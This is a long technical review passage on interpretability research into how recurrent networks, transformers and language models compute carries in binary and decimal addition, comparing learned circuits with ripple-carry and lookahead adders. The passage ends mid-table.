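A linear probe could easily have supported the wrong guess, because it can compute every carry here from the input bits alone, whether or not the network computes it. The same is true of the units carry in decimal.

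### One neuron for the carry

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained a recurrent network to add numbers in base 4. It read one pair of digits at a time, from right to left, and had to output each digit of the sum before receiving the next pair. Like a serial adder, it had to store only the carry.

The network had 20 recurrent tanh neurons. During training, Oliva and Lago-Fernández added random noise to each neuron's total input, in proportion to its previous activation. A little noise changes a neuron's output a lot when the output is near 0, where tanh is steep, but has little effect near 1 or −1, where tanh is almost flat. Training therefore pushed the active neurons' outputs to 1 or −1, while a penalty on large weights made unneeded neurons inactive.

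Six neurons stayed active, and their activations formed 14 tight clusters, each corresponding to one pattern of 1s and −1s. Of the six, only neuron 14 had substantial weights leading back into the recurrent layer. Oliva and Lago-Fernández concluded that it was "presumably" coding the carry.

They showed that the network made no mistakes on the training or validation data, and that a given cluster and input always led to the same next cluster. When they displaced the activations slightly, the activations returned to the cluster centres within a few steps. These results suggest that the network behaves like a machine with a fixed set of states, but they don't show what neuron 14 represents. To test that directly, they could have flipped neuron 14 in the middle of a sum and checked whether the next digit changed by one.

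Even so, the inference that neuron 14 stores the carry is stronger than "presumably" suggests. If the other feedback weights, which are close to zero, have no effect, only neuron 14 passes information to the next step. If it had the same value after a sequence of digits that produced a carry and after one that didn't, the network would treat the next pair of digits identically in both cases and get at least one of them wrong. So if the network never makes mistakes, neuron 14 must have one value for a carry and the other for no carry.

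In a second paper, *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Oliva and Lago-Fernández plotted each neuron's activation separately for steps with and without an incoming carry. A base-2 network had three active neurons. One coded the new carry, one tracked the carry from the previous step, and one behaved like an XOR gate. A base-10 network had ten active neurons, and the carry neuron was the only one they could interpret.

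They then added a feedforward layer, with no memory, between the recurrent layer and the output. In base 10, this left only two active recurrent neurons, both of which handled the carry. They found the same solution in every base they tried.

It makes sense that one neuron can compute the carry. In base 4, the new carry is 1 if the two digits and the old carry total at least 4, and a tanh neuron is well suited to detecting whether a total exceeds a threshold. The output digit is harder to compute because it goes back to 0 when the total reaches 4, which is probably why the networks without the extra layer needed so many other neurons.

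These networks match a ripple-carry adder in that they store the carry, but any recurrent network that outputs each digit before reading the next must store it somewhere to be right every time. The match is therefore less informative than the finding that the networks with the extra layer stored almost nothing else.

Training does not always find this solution. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the best standard recurrent networks trained for comparison scored no higher than 79.4% on its binary addition tests. Its own method, which favours networks with short descriptions, found a much better network after training on the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. In that network, one unit adds the two bits and the old carry, a second holds the new carry, and a third outputs the total minus twice the new carry.

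The paper proves that this network correctly adds any two numbers of any length. The carry starts at 0, and the weights guarantee that if it is right at one position, it is right at the next. The proof is better evidence than any test on examples, but it was possible only because the network was so small.

### From a network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process of working out what a recurrent network does. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), has four steps:

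1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour, for example by describing its memory in different coordinates. Round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Group the activations in its memory into clusters and label the clusters with bits or whole numbers. The network is now a finite state machine, meaning a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each input.
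4. Search for short formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python program that loops over the input.

For binary addition, the network's memory was a vector of just two numbers. Ten thousand of these vectors fell into four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. Written with clearer names, the program it produced computes the following at each position:

output bit = *a* XOR *b* XOR carry

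new carry = 1 if *a* + *b* + carry > 1, and 0 otherwise

These are the two outputs of a full adder, and the loop passes the carry from one position to the next, so the program is a ripple-carry adder. Nobody had set MIPS up to find one, so this result is less open to the objection that people find the circuits they already have in mind.

However, MIPS is biased towards simple answers. It searches for the smallest network that works, and it tried all 24 ways of assigning two-bit labels to the four clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. The labels "output bit" and "carry" come from that choice. We could equally say that the network stores the total of the two input bits and the old carry, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3.

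Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program adds every pair of 10-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still behave differently if its activations drifted away from the clusters. But the table has only 16 entries, one for each combination of the four states and four possible pairs of input bits, and a large test set covers each entry many times. The main remaining doubt is whether the clusters stay separate on inputs much longer than those tested.

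MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so for the other 30, the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract a correct program. They also gave examples from each task to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and asked it to write the program. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 of the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed.

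MIPS failed on addition in bases 3 to 7, even though networks with only two numbers of memory had learned it. Those networks may still have used a carry. According to Michaud and colleagues, noise can put a few wrong entries in a table that a person could still make sense of, and then the search finds no formula that fits. In the journal version, they describe MIPS as a proof of concept.

### Why one network carries and another does not

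The most important difference is probably how the networks receive the numbers. Primozic's network received all sixteen bits at once, so a single neuron could add up everything it needed. The base-4 network had to output its first digit after receiving only the first pair of digits.

A network can learn to carry even when it doesn't receive the digits in aligned pairs. *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (2015) describes a recurrent network that read strings such as "101+1=" and wrote the answer lowest bit first. It had several stacks, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. In a network that could add numbers longer than those it was trained on, one stack switched between two states depending on whether there was a carry. This carry is more informative than the one in the base-4 network because this network had read both numbers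 in full before it began to answer, so it could in principle have added them some other way.

Recurrence alone doesn't produce a carry. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network to add two whole numbers modulo 113, with each number given as a single token. The network learned periodic features similar to Primozic's waves. The input had no separate digits to carry between, although the task differed as well as the format.

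A network may also carry because people gave it the procedure. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) builds the steps of a ripple-carry adder into templates for the network to follow. The network's carries are therefore not evidence of what a network would discover by itself.

Depth matters too, but less than Primozic expected. Three layers are too few to pass a carry along eight positions one layer at a time. But each carry depends only on whether a weighted total of the lower bits reaches a threshold, so a single layer of tanh neurons could compute all the carries at once. Such a network would have a neuron for every carry, but it wouldn't be a ripple-carry adder, because no carry would depend on another, or a lookahead adder, because it would have no block labels. Finding carry neurons in a feedforward network is therefore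 only weak evidence that the network learned a textbook adder.

The activation function affects how many neurons the analogue method needs. In the 3-bit example, bit 2 goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and to 1 again as the sum increases. One neuron with Primozic's activation function can produce this pattern, but a tanh neuron rises only once, so the network would need to combine several. This may be why he couldn't get a tanh-only network of the same size to work.

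The same function can also support logic gates. In *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, Primozic used it in recurrent networks for tasks other than addition. One network learned to output −1, −1, 1 over and over using two bits of memory and two gates, XNOR (the opposite of XOR) and NOT. Another, trained to check whether parentheses were balanced, kept an analogue count that changed by 0.04 with each parenthesis. Whether a network used logic gates or an analogue count seems to have depended more on the task than on the function.

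These comparisons are only suggestive, because the networks differ in several ways at once. Nobody in these studies trained the same network on the same sums and changed only the order in which the bits arrived.

The analogue method also becomes impractical for long numbers. With 8-bit numbers, a neuron that adds up every bit needs its largest weight to be 128 times its smallest. With 64-bit numbers, the ratio would be 2⁶³, but the 32-bit format networks commonly use for weights and activations keeps only about 24 significant bits, so the lowest bits would be lost in rounding. By contrast, storing a carry takes one bit of memory however long the numbers are.

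## Can a circuit written down in advance be confirmed in a trained network?

Michaud and colleagues trained their networks first and extracted a program afterwards. Lu and colleagues, who presented their study of binary increment in July 2026, started with a program for adding 1 to a binary number. They used it to predict what would be inside a transformer, then checked trained transformers against the predictions. They report that every prediction held, but their scores are weaker evidence about the circuit than they seem, and a few are hard to reconcile with each other.

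### A program with three variables

The program follows the conventions of B-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute, in which every value is true or false. For each position in the number, it computes:

copied bit = the input bit at that position

carry = 1 if all the lower bits are 1, and 0 otherwise

output bit = copied bit XOR carry

The lowest position has no lower bits, so its carry is always 1, and this is how the 1 gets added. Here the program works out 1011 + 1, or 11 + 1 in decimal:

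| | Highest bit | | | Lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 1100, or 12.

Lu and colleagues get a causal model by turning each line of the program into a variable. If we set the highest carry to 1, the highest output bit changes from 1 to 0. Setting the highest copied bit to 0 has the same effect. Changing either one always changes the output because of the XOR.

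The causal model also implies where in the network each value should appear. Copying a bit from another position requires attention, so the copied bit should appear after an attention block. Lu and colleagues treat the carry and the output as calculations within a single position, so they expect each to appear after an MLP. Since the output depends on the carry, they conclude that the network needs two MLPs and therefore two layers.

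B-RASP itself doesn't imply that the carry belongs in an MLP. An MLP processes one token position at a time, but the carry depends on bits at many positions. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) gives a B-RASP program for the same task that computes the carry with attention. At each position, attention checks the lower bits for a 0, and there is a carry if there is none. Under that program, the carry would appear after an attention block.

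### Scores at the predicted places

The transformers had two layers and 403,840 parameters. Each read a number from its highest bit to its lowest, then a separator, and wrote the answer one bit at a time in the same order. Lu and colleagues trained separate networks for numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, with five random starting points for each length. For numbers of up to 16 bits, they trained on half of all possible inputs and tested on the other half. For longer numbers, they split a random sample of 50,000. Test accuracy was 1.00 at every length.

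They then used DAS to look for one direction per variable, at four places in the network. They used only pairs of inputs in which the variable differed, so a swap that did nothing would score 0. The interchange intervention accuracies at 16 bits were:

| | After layer 1 attention | After layer 1 MLP | After layer 2 attention | After layer 2 MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | **0.98** | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
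| Carry | 0.53 | **0.96** | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Output bit | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | **0.97** |

The scores in bold are at the predicted places, and each is the highest in its row. An untrained network scored about 0.50 on all three variables. When Lu and colleagues replaced the XOR in the causal model, the score for the output fell to 0.52 with AND and 0.54 with OR. In a one-layer network, the lowest score among the three variables was 0.61.

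The high scores depended on searching for directions. Swaps of individual neurons scored only 0.59–0.73, lower even than swaps along the directions found by linear probes.

As a further check, Lu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of features without labels and describes each activation vector using only a few of them, in this case 8 out of 1,024. For each variable, one feature had a correlation of at least 0.93 with it and lay at an angle of about 24 to 34 degrees to the direction DAS had found, which is far closer than chance in a space of 128 dimensions. This makes it less likely that the directions are an artifact of DAS. But these features were the best matches out of 1,024, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the causal evidence comes only from the swaps.

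Lu and colleagues also trained recurrent networks of the same size, which failed. The best, an LSTM, got 71% of 8-bit numbers right and 7% of 16-bit numbers. They explain this with a theoretical result that the number of states a recurrent network needs grows exponentially with the length. A network that must write the highest bit first has to remember the whole number, unlike the networks in the last section, which read the lowest digits first and stored only a carry. But remembering 16 bits takes only 16 bits of memory. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, count the states of a recurrent network as 2 to the power of its total bits of memory. The LSTM's memory vector had 223 numbers, so even at one bit each it had far more states than it needed, and it probably failed because of training.

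### Rivals that also give the right answer

The AND and OR controls are weak because they compute functions other than adding 1. For 1011 + 1, OR gives 1111 and AND gives 0011. A network that gets every answer right can't be using either rule, so we could have excluded both without looking inside it. Lu and colleagues report no tests of rival circuits that also add 1 correctly.

It is easy to construct one. Let *b* be the copied bit and *m* the number of 0s among the lower bits. Then

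output = *b* + ReLU(1 − *m*) − 2 ReLU(*b* − *m*)

If there are no 0s, this equals 1 − *b*, so the bit flips. If there is at least one, both ReLU terms are 0 and the output is *b*. An attention block can supply *b* and the average number of 0s, and a single MLP can compute the output from them. One layer is therefore enough in principle, because the carry doesn't have to be computed first. The score of 0.61 for one layer may reflect the solution that training happened to find.

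In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) describe another rival procedure, which they found in small transformers trained on nearly the same task. They worked it out by altering the partly written answer and the position signals. When the highest bit came first, the network located the last 0 in the input, copied everything before it, wrote a 1, and filled the rest with 0s. For 1011, this means copying the first 1, writing a 1 in place of the 0, and adding two 0s, which gives 1100.

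This procedure needs a 0 to replace, so it fails on numbers such as 111, where the answer is one bit longer. Zhang and colleagues predicted that failure, and their networks got every such number wrong. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues partly fixed the problem in a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), by including more of these numbers in training. Networks trained with a lower learning rate followed the procedure less consistently. Networks that wrote the lowest bit first used a different one, in which they wrote 0s until they had written a 1 and then copied the remaining bits.

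An interchange intervention can distinguish the copying procedure from the three-variable program. Suppose we change the third copied bit in 1011 from 1 to 0 while leaving the carry at 1. The program now outputs 1, but a network that fills everything after the last 0 with 0s still outputs 0. In random 16-bit numbers, the carry is 1 at about two positions, so a network that ignored the copied bit at those positions would score about 0.88. The reported score of 0.98 counts against the copying procedure, although Lu and colleagues don't make this comparison.

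Even a perfect score on all three variables would not show how the network finds the carry, because the program specifies only the finished carries, which are the same in ripple-carry and lookahead adders. Adding 1 is an easy case for an adder. In carry-lookahead terms, every 0 in the input is a *kill*, every 1 is a *propagate*, and no position generates a carry of its own. The task format also makes a ripple from one output position to the next impossible. The network writes the highest bit first and can't use later positions, so when it needs a carry, it hasn't yet reached the lower output bits. It has to calculate each carry from the input bits in a few steps.

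The MLP after the first attention block works only on what is already at that position, so the information about the lower bits must have arrived by then. If it had arrived as a single number, such as the average of the lower bits, swapping that number would have moved the carry too. The carry's low score after the attention block, 0.53, suggests that the information is spread over several directions. Lu and colleagues list the restriction to one direction per variable and the simplicity of the program among the study's limitations.

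### Scores that are hard to explain

The score of 0.97 for the output bit is almost guaranteed. After the last MLP, the network reads out its answer by computing a weighted sum of the activations for each possible next token. The difference between the weights for 1 and the weights for 0 is a direction in activation space. Swapping activations along that direction will swap the output of any accurate network, whatever circuit produced it.

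*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) shows that a test at the output can fail to distinguish a correct explanation from a random one. It used transformers compiled from programs, where the true circuit is known, and tested how well pairs of directions explained the effect of removing a particular part of the circuit. At intermediate steps, the true pair explained the effect almost perfectly and beat 500 random pairs. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the true one.

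The same reasoning about the readout casts doubt on the carry's score of 0.92 after the last MLP. Suppose two inputs, A and B, have different carries but the same output bit, say 0, at some position. Swapping the carry should change the output to 1, whichever input is the base. But the readout is a weighted sum, so if moving from A's value to B's raises the score for 1, moving from B's value to A's must lower it, and at most one of the two swaps can succeed. Half of all pairs with different carries have the same output bit, so no direction at that point should score above 0.75, unless the network's final rescaling step does something unusual. Lu and colleagues explain the 0.92 by saying that the carry persists in the residual stream. It may well persist, but no MLP is left to combine it with the copied bit.

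The control score for the OR version, 0.54, is also oddly low. XOR and OR disagree only when the copied bit and the carry are both 1, which happens at about one position in 16 for random 16-bit numbers. The direction that sets the network's output should therefore pass more than 90% of the OR tests, and DAS is supposed to find the best direction available. Even if Lu and colleagues had used every combination of copied bit and carry equally often, the expected score would be about 0.8.

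A control with subtraction has the same problem. Lu and colleagues tested the causal model for adding 1 on a network trained to subtract 1, and the output scored 0.52. But for random 16-bit numbers, adding 1 and subtracting 1 give the same bit at about 14 of the 16 positions. Some detail of how they chose the pairs may explain these figures, but the sampling they describe does not. Until someone repeats the experiment, the low control scores are weak evidence that the test can distinguish between circuits.

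### The pass mark

Lu and colleagues count a variable as present if its score is above 0.95. They report that every variable passes at every length, and would also pass at a threshold of 0.90. At 0.99, only the copied bit in 8-bit numbers passes. For 24-bit numbers, the carry scores 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the five networks, so some of the five probably scored below 0.95.

A score of 0.95 means that one prediction in 20 was wrong, even though the networks made no mistakes on the test numbers. Either the directions are slightly off or the program is an imperfect description of the network. The score is also an average over positions. At 16 bits, the carry can vary at 15 positions, and if 14 of them scored 1.00 and the last scored 0.40, the average would be 0.96. Lu and colleagues report that scores for the carry fall as the chain gets longer, but the main text doesn't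 give the score for each position.

The longest chains are also the hardest to test. Only two of the 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, 0111111111111111 and 1111111111111111, carry into the highest bit. Every pair used to test that carry must include one of them, so the 1,000 pairs held back for scoring reuse the same two numbers as the 2,000 pairs used to find the direction. At 24 bits, a random sample of 50,000 numbers has less than a 1% chance of containing even one that carries into the highest bit. The perfect test accuracy at that length is therefore almost no evidence about the longest carries. The main text doesn't explain where the pairs for testing those carries came from.

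### Watching the circuit form

Lu and colleagues also used their scores to follow training. The networks showed grokking, meaning they generalised suddenly, long after memorising the training examples. A 16-bit network had memorised the half of the numbers it was trained on by about step 1,800 but didn't reach 99% accuracy on the other half until about step 18,600.

At 500 points during training, Lu and colleagues repeated the search for each variable at the place where it scored highest in the finished network. The lowest of the three scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 until about step 12,500, then rose above 0.95 by step 18,600. The score for the copied bit rose first, around step 14,500, followed by the carry around 16,000 and the output around 17,200. By contrast, the overall size of the weights, a common measure of progress, fell gradually from about step 5,000, with no sudden change.

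If these scores are right, they are more informative than the size of the weights because they refer to specific quantities. They don't give earlier warning than test accuracy, which rose at the same time. Lu and colleagues interpret the order as the parts of the circuit assembling one after another, but every score depends on the network's final output. Swapping the copied bit can't succeed until the later layers turn it into the right answer, so a high score there requires much of the rest of the circuit to be working.

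The output's low score during memorisation is also surprising. From step 1,800, the network answered correctly for every number in its training half, so the last layer must already have had a direction that set the answer for those numbers. A score that stayed near 0.5 would make sense only if the test pairs came mostly from numbers the network still got wrong.

### A formula that a network did not follow

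A prediction written down in advance can fail, and one did in a study of a different arithmetic task. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number *N* when it is written in base *B*. The digit at position *D*, counting from 0, is

⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 its digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15. One way to apply the formula is to compute *B*ᴰ, divide *N* by it, round down, and take the remainder on division by *B*.

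The networks appeared to follow the formula. They averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of *N* and *B* that they had not seen, and linear probes could recover the formula's intermediate quantities from their activations. The quotient was easiest to recover at the token position that held *D*, where the probes explained 96% of its variation.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions received from the *D* position by replacing the information passed along that route with the corresponding information from another input. When the other input had a different *N* or a different *B*, the answer never changed. If the route had carried the quotient, both changes should have affected the answer. When only *D* differed, the network gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carried *D* and nothing about *N* or *B* that affected the answer.

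In a wider search, Darade and Thorat found that *N*, *B* and *D* mostly reached the output separately and were combined there. They didn't work out how the output positions combined them, so the formula's steps could still occur there. They also found that probes could read the intermediate quantities fairly well even before training, in some cases nearly as well as afterwards.

Researchers can also extract a program from the network instead of choosing one in advance. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent but very large program, then remove every part that makes little difference to its answers. They accept the shortened program if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The method often recovered a short, readable program, such as one that counts open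 brackets, from small transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. It did not do so for transformers that failed on longer inputs.

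## Do transformers handle decimal carries as a designed adder does?

In decimal addition, a carry can start in any column, whereas adding 1 to a binary number can only start a carry in the lowest column. A transformer that writes the highest digit first also has to work out whether a carry will reach that digit, possibly from the lowest column, before it writes anything.

Small transformers trained only to add learn to sort columns into the three groups that a carry-lookahead adder uses, and the best of them make almost no mistakes. Researchers have not established how these networks combine the groups, the step that distinguishes one designed adder from another. The pretrained language models tested so far handle carries from the next column well but carries from farther away less well.

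### Networks that see two columns ahead

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The model computed each answer digit in a separate stream. For the thousands digit, one head read the two thousands digits and added them, ignoring carries. Another read the hundreds digits and classified their sum as 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more. The third read the tens digits and registered only whether they produced a carry. Quirke and Barez believe that the MLP memorised the right digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they did not test this. On sums without carries, ablating the adding head raised the loss (the training measure of error) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

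Quirke and Barez's one-layer network can't account for a carry that starts three columns away. It could add 45 and 55, but it failed on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry starts in the units and crosses both the tens and the hundreds. They predicted this failure from their analysis before confirming it. A rule that used only the two columns to the right of each digit would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong, and a later one-layer network built to reproduce theirs got 1.26% wrong. If the test used ordinary random sums, this two-column limit explains nearly all the errors.

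*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) describes the same subtasks, including one that checks for totals of 9. It reports that one attention head adds the digits and another brings in the carry.

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studied six two-layer networks that added three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The networks produced all three answer digits at once, so the order of writing them was not a factor, and all six reached perfect accuracy. The first layer added the digits in each column and sorted the sums into 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more. In the second layer, one attention head helped decide where a carry was due, and the final MLP added it.

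The evidence for the MLP's role is unusually clear. Ablating the final MLP reduced accuracy to 0.14 or less on digits that needed a carry, but left it at 0.89 or more on the others. When Kruthoff added the missing 1 by hand, this corrected 86–100% of the failed digit positions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar division in a sparse-attention network trained on two-digit sums. The first layer attended to the digits, and the second attended to the carry only when there was one to add.

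Kruthoff compares the two-layer network to a full adder, with the first layer as one half adder and the final MLP as the second XOR gate. But three-digit sums are too short to distinguish a ripple-carry adder from a lookahead adder. Nothing carries into the units, so the carry into the tens is 1 only if the units generate. The carry into the hundreds is 1 if the tens generate, or if the tens propagate and the units generate. Both designs compute exactly these quantities.

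The learned circuit also depended on the training data. After training on 150,150 three-digit sums and 100 six-digit ones, a network got 93% of six-digit sums right. Its attention looked much the same as before, but ablating its final MLP mostly damaged digits that did not need a carry.

### Three labels and a rule for combining them

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, tried to fix the one-layer network's failure on long carries. Adding a second layer helped, but adding attention heads did not, and more training on hard sums only made learning faster. They have since retitled the paper and extended it to 46 networks. The account below follows the newest version except where noted.

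In their description, the network gives each column one of three labels:

| Total of the two digits | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 | A carry goes out |
| 9 | U | Uncertain: a carry goes out only if one comes in |
| 8 or less | 0 | No carry goes out |

The units column is never U, because nothing can carry into it. A rule called TriAdd combines the labels of two neighbouring columns by keeping the higher column's label unless it is U, in which case it takes the lower column's label. Applying TriAdd from any column down to the units always gives 0 or 1, which is the *resolved carry* out of that starting column. Each answer digit is the last digit of the sum of its column's total and the resolved carry from the column to its right.

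Take 55555 + 44445:

| | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Label | U | U | U | U | 1 |
| Resolved carry out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry out of the ten-thousands column becomes the first digit of the answer, 100000. The network has to output that 1 first, even though the 1 depends entirely on the units. If the last 5 of 44445 were a 4, the units would total 9, no column would carry, and the answer would be 99999.

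### The same labels as in a lookahead adder

The labels 1, U and 0 are defined exactly as the lookahead adder's *generate*, *propagate* and *kill*. TriAdd also gives the same result as the adder's rule for combining neighbouring labels, for all nine possible pairs. In both, the result is the label in the higher position if that label is *generate* or *kill*, and the label in the lower position if the higher one is *propagate*.

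Quirke and colleagues never mention carry-lookahead adders and call their algorithms novel. This makes the resemblance more interesting as evidence, because they weren't looking for a lookahead adder when they found the labels that one uses.

An earlier version of the paper defined TriAdd the same way, except that combining U with U gave "no carry" instead of U. This still works if we begin at the units, because the lower value is then always settled. But it fails if we combine the top two columns first. In 55555 + 44445, they would become "no carry", and the first digit of the answer would be 0. The earlier rule can therefore only pass a settled carry upwards, as a ripple-carry adder does. To group columns freely, as a lookahead adder does, the rule must be able to mark a whole block as propagating a carry.

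### Evidence from inside the networks

Of the 46 networks, 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. Quirke and colleagues count 29 as more than 99.99% accurate. The two-layer addition-only networks for numbers of 5 to 13 digits each made at most three errors in a million sums, while the one for 14-digit numbers made 199.

A million random 13-digit sums should include only about three in which a carry crosses six or more columns, so even a test of that size may hardly test long carries. Quirke and colleagues made such cases common in training by altering digits so that more columns totalled 9. The error rates are good evidence about long carries only if the test sums were altered in the same way.

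An automated search found components for the expected subtasks throughout the accurate networks. In the networks Quirke and colleagues examined most closely, the outputs of some attention heads formed three clusters, one for each label. They also patched activations in four networks, two that only add and two that also subtract, and the answers changed as the algorithm predicts. When they gradually moved the carry signal from one value to the other, the answer digit switched abruptly, as if the network were applying a threshold.

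They also tested whether the components they had identified were enough to do the sum. A five-digit network has 152 components, counting each attention head and MLP separately at every token position. Ablating all but the 48 on their map preserved 94% of the original accuracy, whereas keeping 48 random components preserved 0%. Under a harsher form of ablation, the mapped components preserved 62%.

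The random set is an easy control to beat. Leaving out a single essential component can ruin every answer, so almost any random third of the network would fail. The 0.94 is more informative. It shows that the map includes most of what the network needs, but not that those 48 components compute labels and combine them with TriAdd.

Ablating components one at a time can also miss important ones. In a network that adds and subtracts, keeping only the mapped components caused errors in some subtraction digits until Quirke and colleagues restored about ten attention heads. Three heads in the last layer supplied the same borrow (subtraction's version of a carry). Patching all three together always changed the digit, while patching only one had almost no effect.

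### Chain or tree?

A ripple-carry adder combines the columns in a chain from the units up, while a lookahead adder combines them in a tree of blocks. To show that these networks match one and not the other, we would need to observe which order they follow.

Quirke and colleagues spell out the resolved carry twice as a chain, in opposite directions. Their main formula works down from the highest column, while their step-by-step account of a five-digit network works up from the units. Both give the same answer because the rule is associative, but the intermediate quantities differ. Working up produces only finished carries, whereas working down produces facts such as "the top three columns all propagate", which a ripple-carry adder never computes.

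The step-by-step account can't be literally right about where each step happens. In that account, a first-layer attention head computes the carry out of the thousands using a carry that the first layer computed at an earlier token position. But first-layer heads can read only the tokens and their positions, so either that head must work from the digits directly or a later layer must compute part of the carry.

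A two-layer network is too shallow for the simplest version of either design. It can't pass a carry across 13 columns one layer at a time, and it can't combine 13 labels in pairs, because that takes four rounds. It must combine many columns in one step, and there are at least two ways to do that.

One way to resolve a carry is to find the nearest lower column that isn't U and copy its label. This would give the right carry without a chain or a tree. Attention is well suited to it, because a head can in principle put nearly all its weight on one position. Quirke and colleagues show that the resolved carry reaches the answer position, but say they have not established that any single head selects the deciding digit.

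The other is to add up all the lower columns with weights that shrink tenfold per column, and carry if the total reaches 1. For 55555 + 44445 the total is

0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 + 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 1

When the digits are read as decimal fractions, 55555 + 44444 becomes 0.99999. This is the decimal version of the analogue method in Primozic's binary network, and it needs no labels. Quirke and colleagues report a hint of this method in their networks for 10 to 13 digits, where the activations for "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together. They think this fits a place-value code squeezed into a limited range. Rounding limits the method to about seven columns in the usual 32-bit format, so a test on much longer carries could rule it out.

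The order in which networks learn the digits is weaker evidence, because they need not compute the digits in that order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers learned the highest digit first and then worked downwards. This gives some reason to doubt that they build a ripple-carry adder, which passes carries from the units upwards.

### Letting the network start at the units

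A masked diffusion model starts with the whole answer hidden and can fill in the digits in any order, not just from left to right. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, trained a two-layer model of this kind to add 32-digit numbers. They connect the task to designed adders by labelling the columns of each sum *kill*, *propagate* and *generate*, but these labels describe the sums, not the network's activations.

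When the network had to fill in the lowest digit first, it got every test sum right, including those with at least 28 *propagate* columns in a row. This order makes each step easy because the carry can be worked out from the previous column. If that column contains 4 and 5 and its answer digit is 0, a carry must have come in, so one must also go out. The written digits preserve the carry information between steps, so the whole process resembles a ripple-carry adder, however the network computes each step.

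The usual procedure instead fills in whichever digit the network is most confident about. On the longest carries, this caused errors in 0.8% of sums, and in 9.2% after training with a method that favours confident digits. Where the run of *propagate* columns ended below the top column, every error was in the column just above the run. There, the network seemed to use the carry going out in place of the one coming in. For example, 5 + 1 with a carry coming in should give 7, but the network wrote 6, as if the column's own *kill* label meant that no carry had arrived.

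Kim and No looked at 751 cases in which the second network filled in that column before any of the run below it. It used the column's own outgoing carry every time, which was correct in 441 cases and wrong in 310. LLaDA-8B, a pretrained diffusion language model, showed the same weakness. It failed on 8.5% of 200 sums with 28 *propagate* columns, but on none when it had to start from the units column.

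### How far ahead pretrained language models look

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposed that ordinary language models look only one column ahead for a carry. If that column's total determines the carry, the model uses that carry. If not, the model picks one of the possible carries at random. In lookahead terms, the model would label the next column but never combine labels.

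They tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma-2, all of which write one digit per token, on three-digit sums. There are 19 possible column totals, from 0 to 18, and only 9 leaves the carry open. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predicted that the first digit would be right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of the time. The measured figures were:

| | No example given | One example given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
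| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The prediction treats all 19 totals as equally likely, but two random digits total 9 one time in ten. Guessing at random in those cases gives 95% accuracy, and always assuming no carry gives about 95.5%. No rule that looks only at the next column can do better on random digits, so Gemma-2-9B must be using more than that column.

A second experiment makes this clearer. Baeumel and colleagues built separate sets of 100 sums for each kind of carry. When the tens did not total 9, all three models got at least 96% of the first digits right. When the tens did total 9, accuracy fell:

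| | Units carry | Units don't carry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
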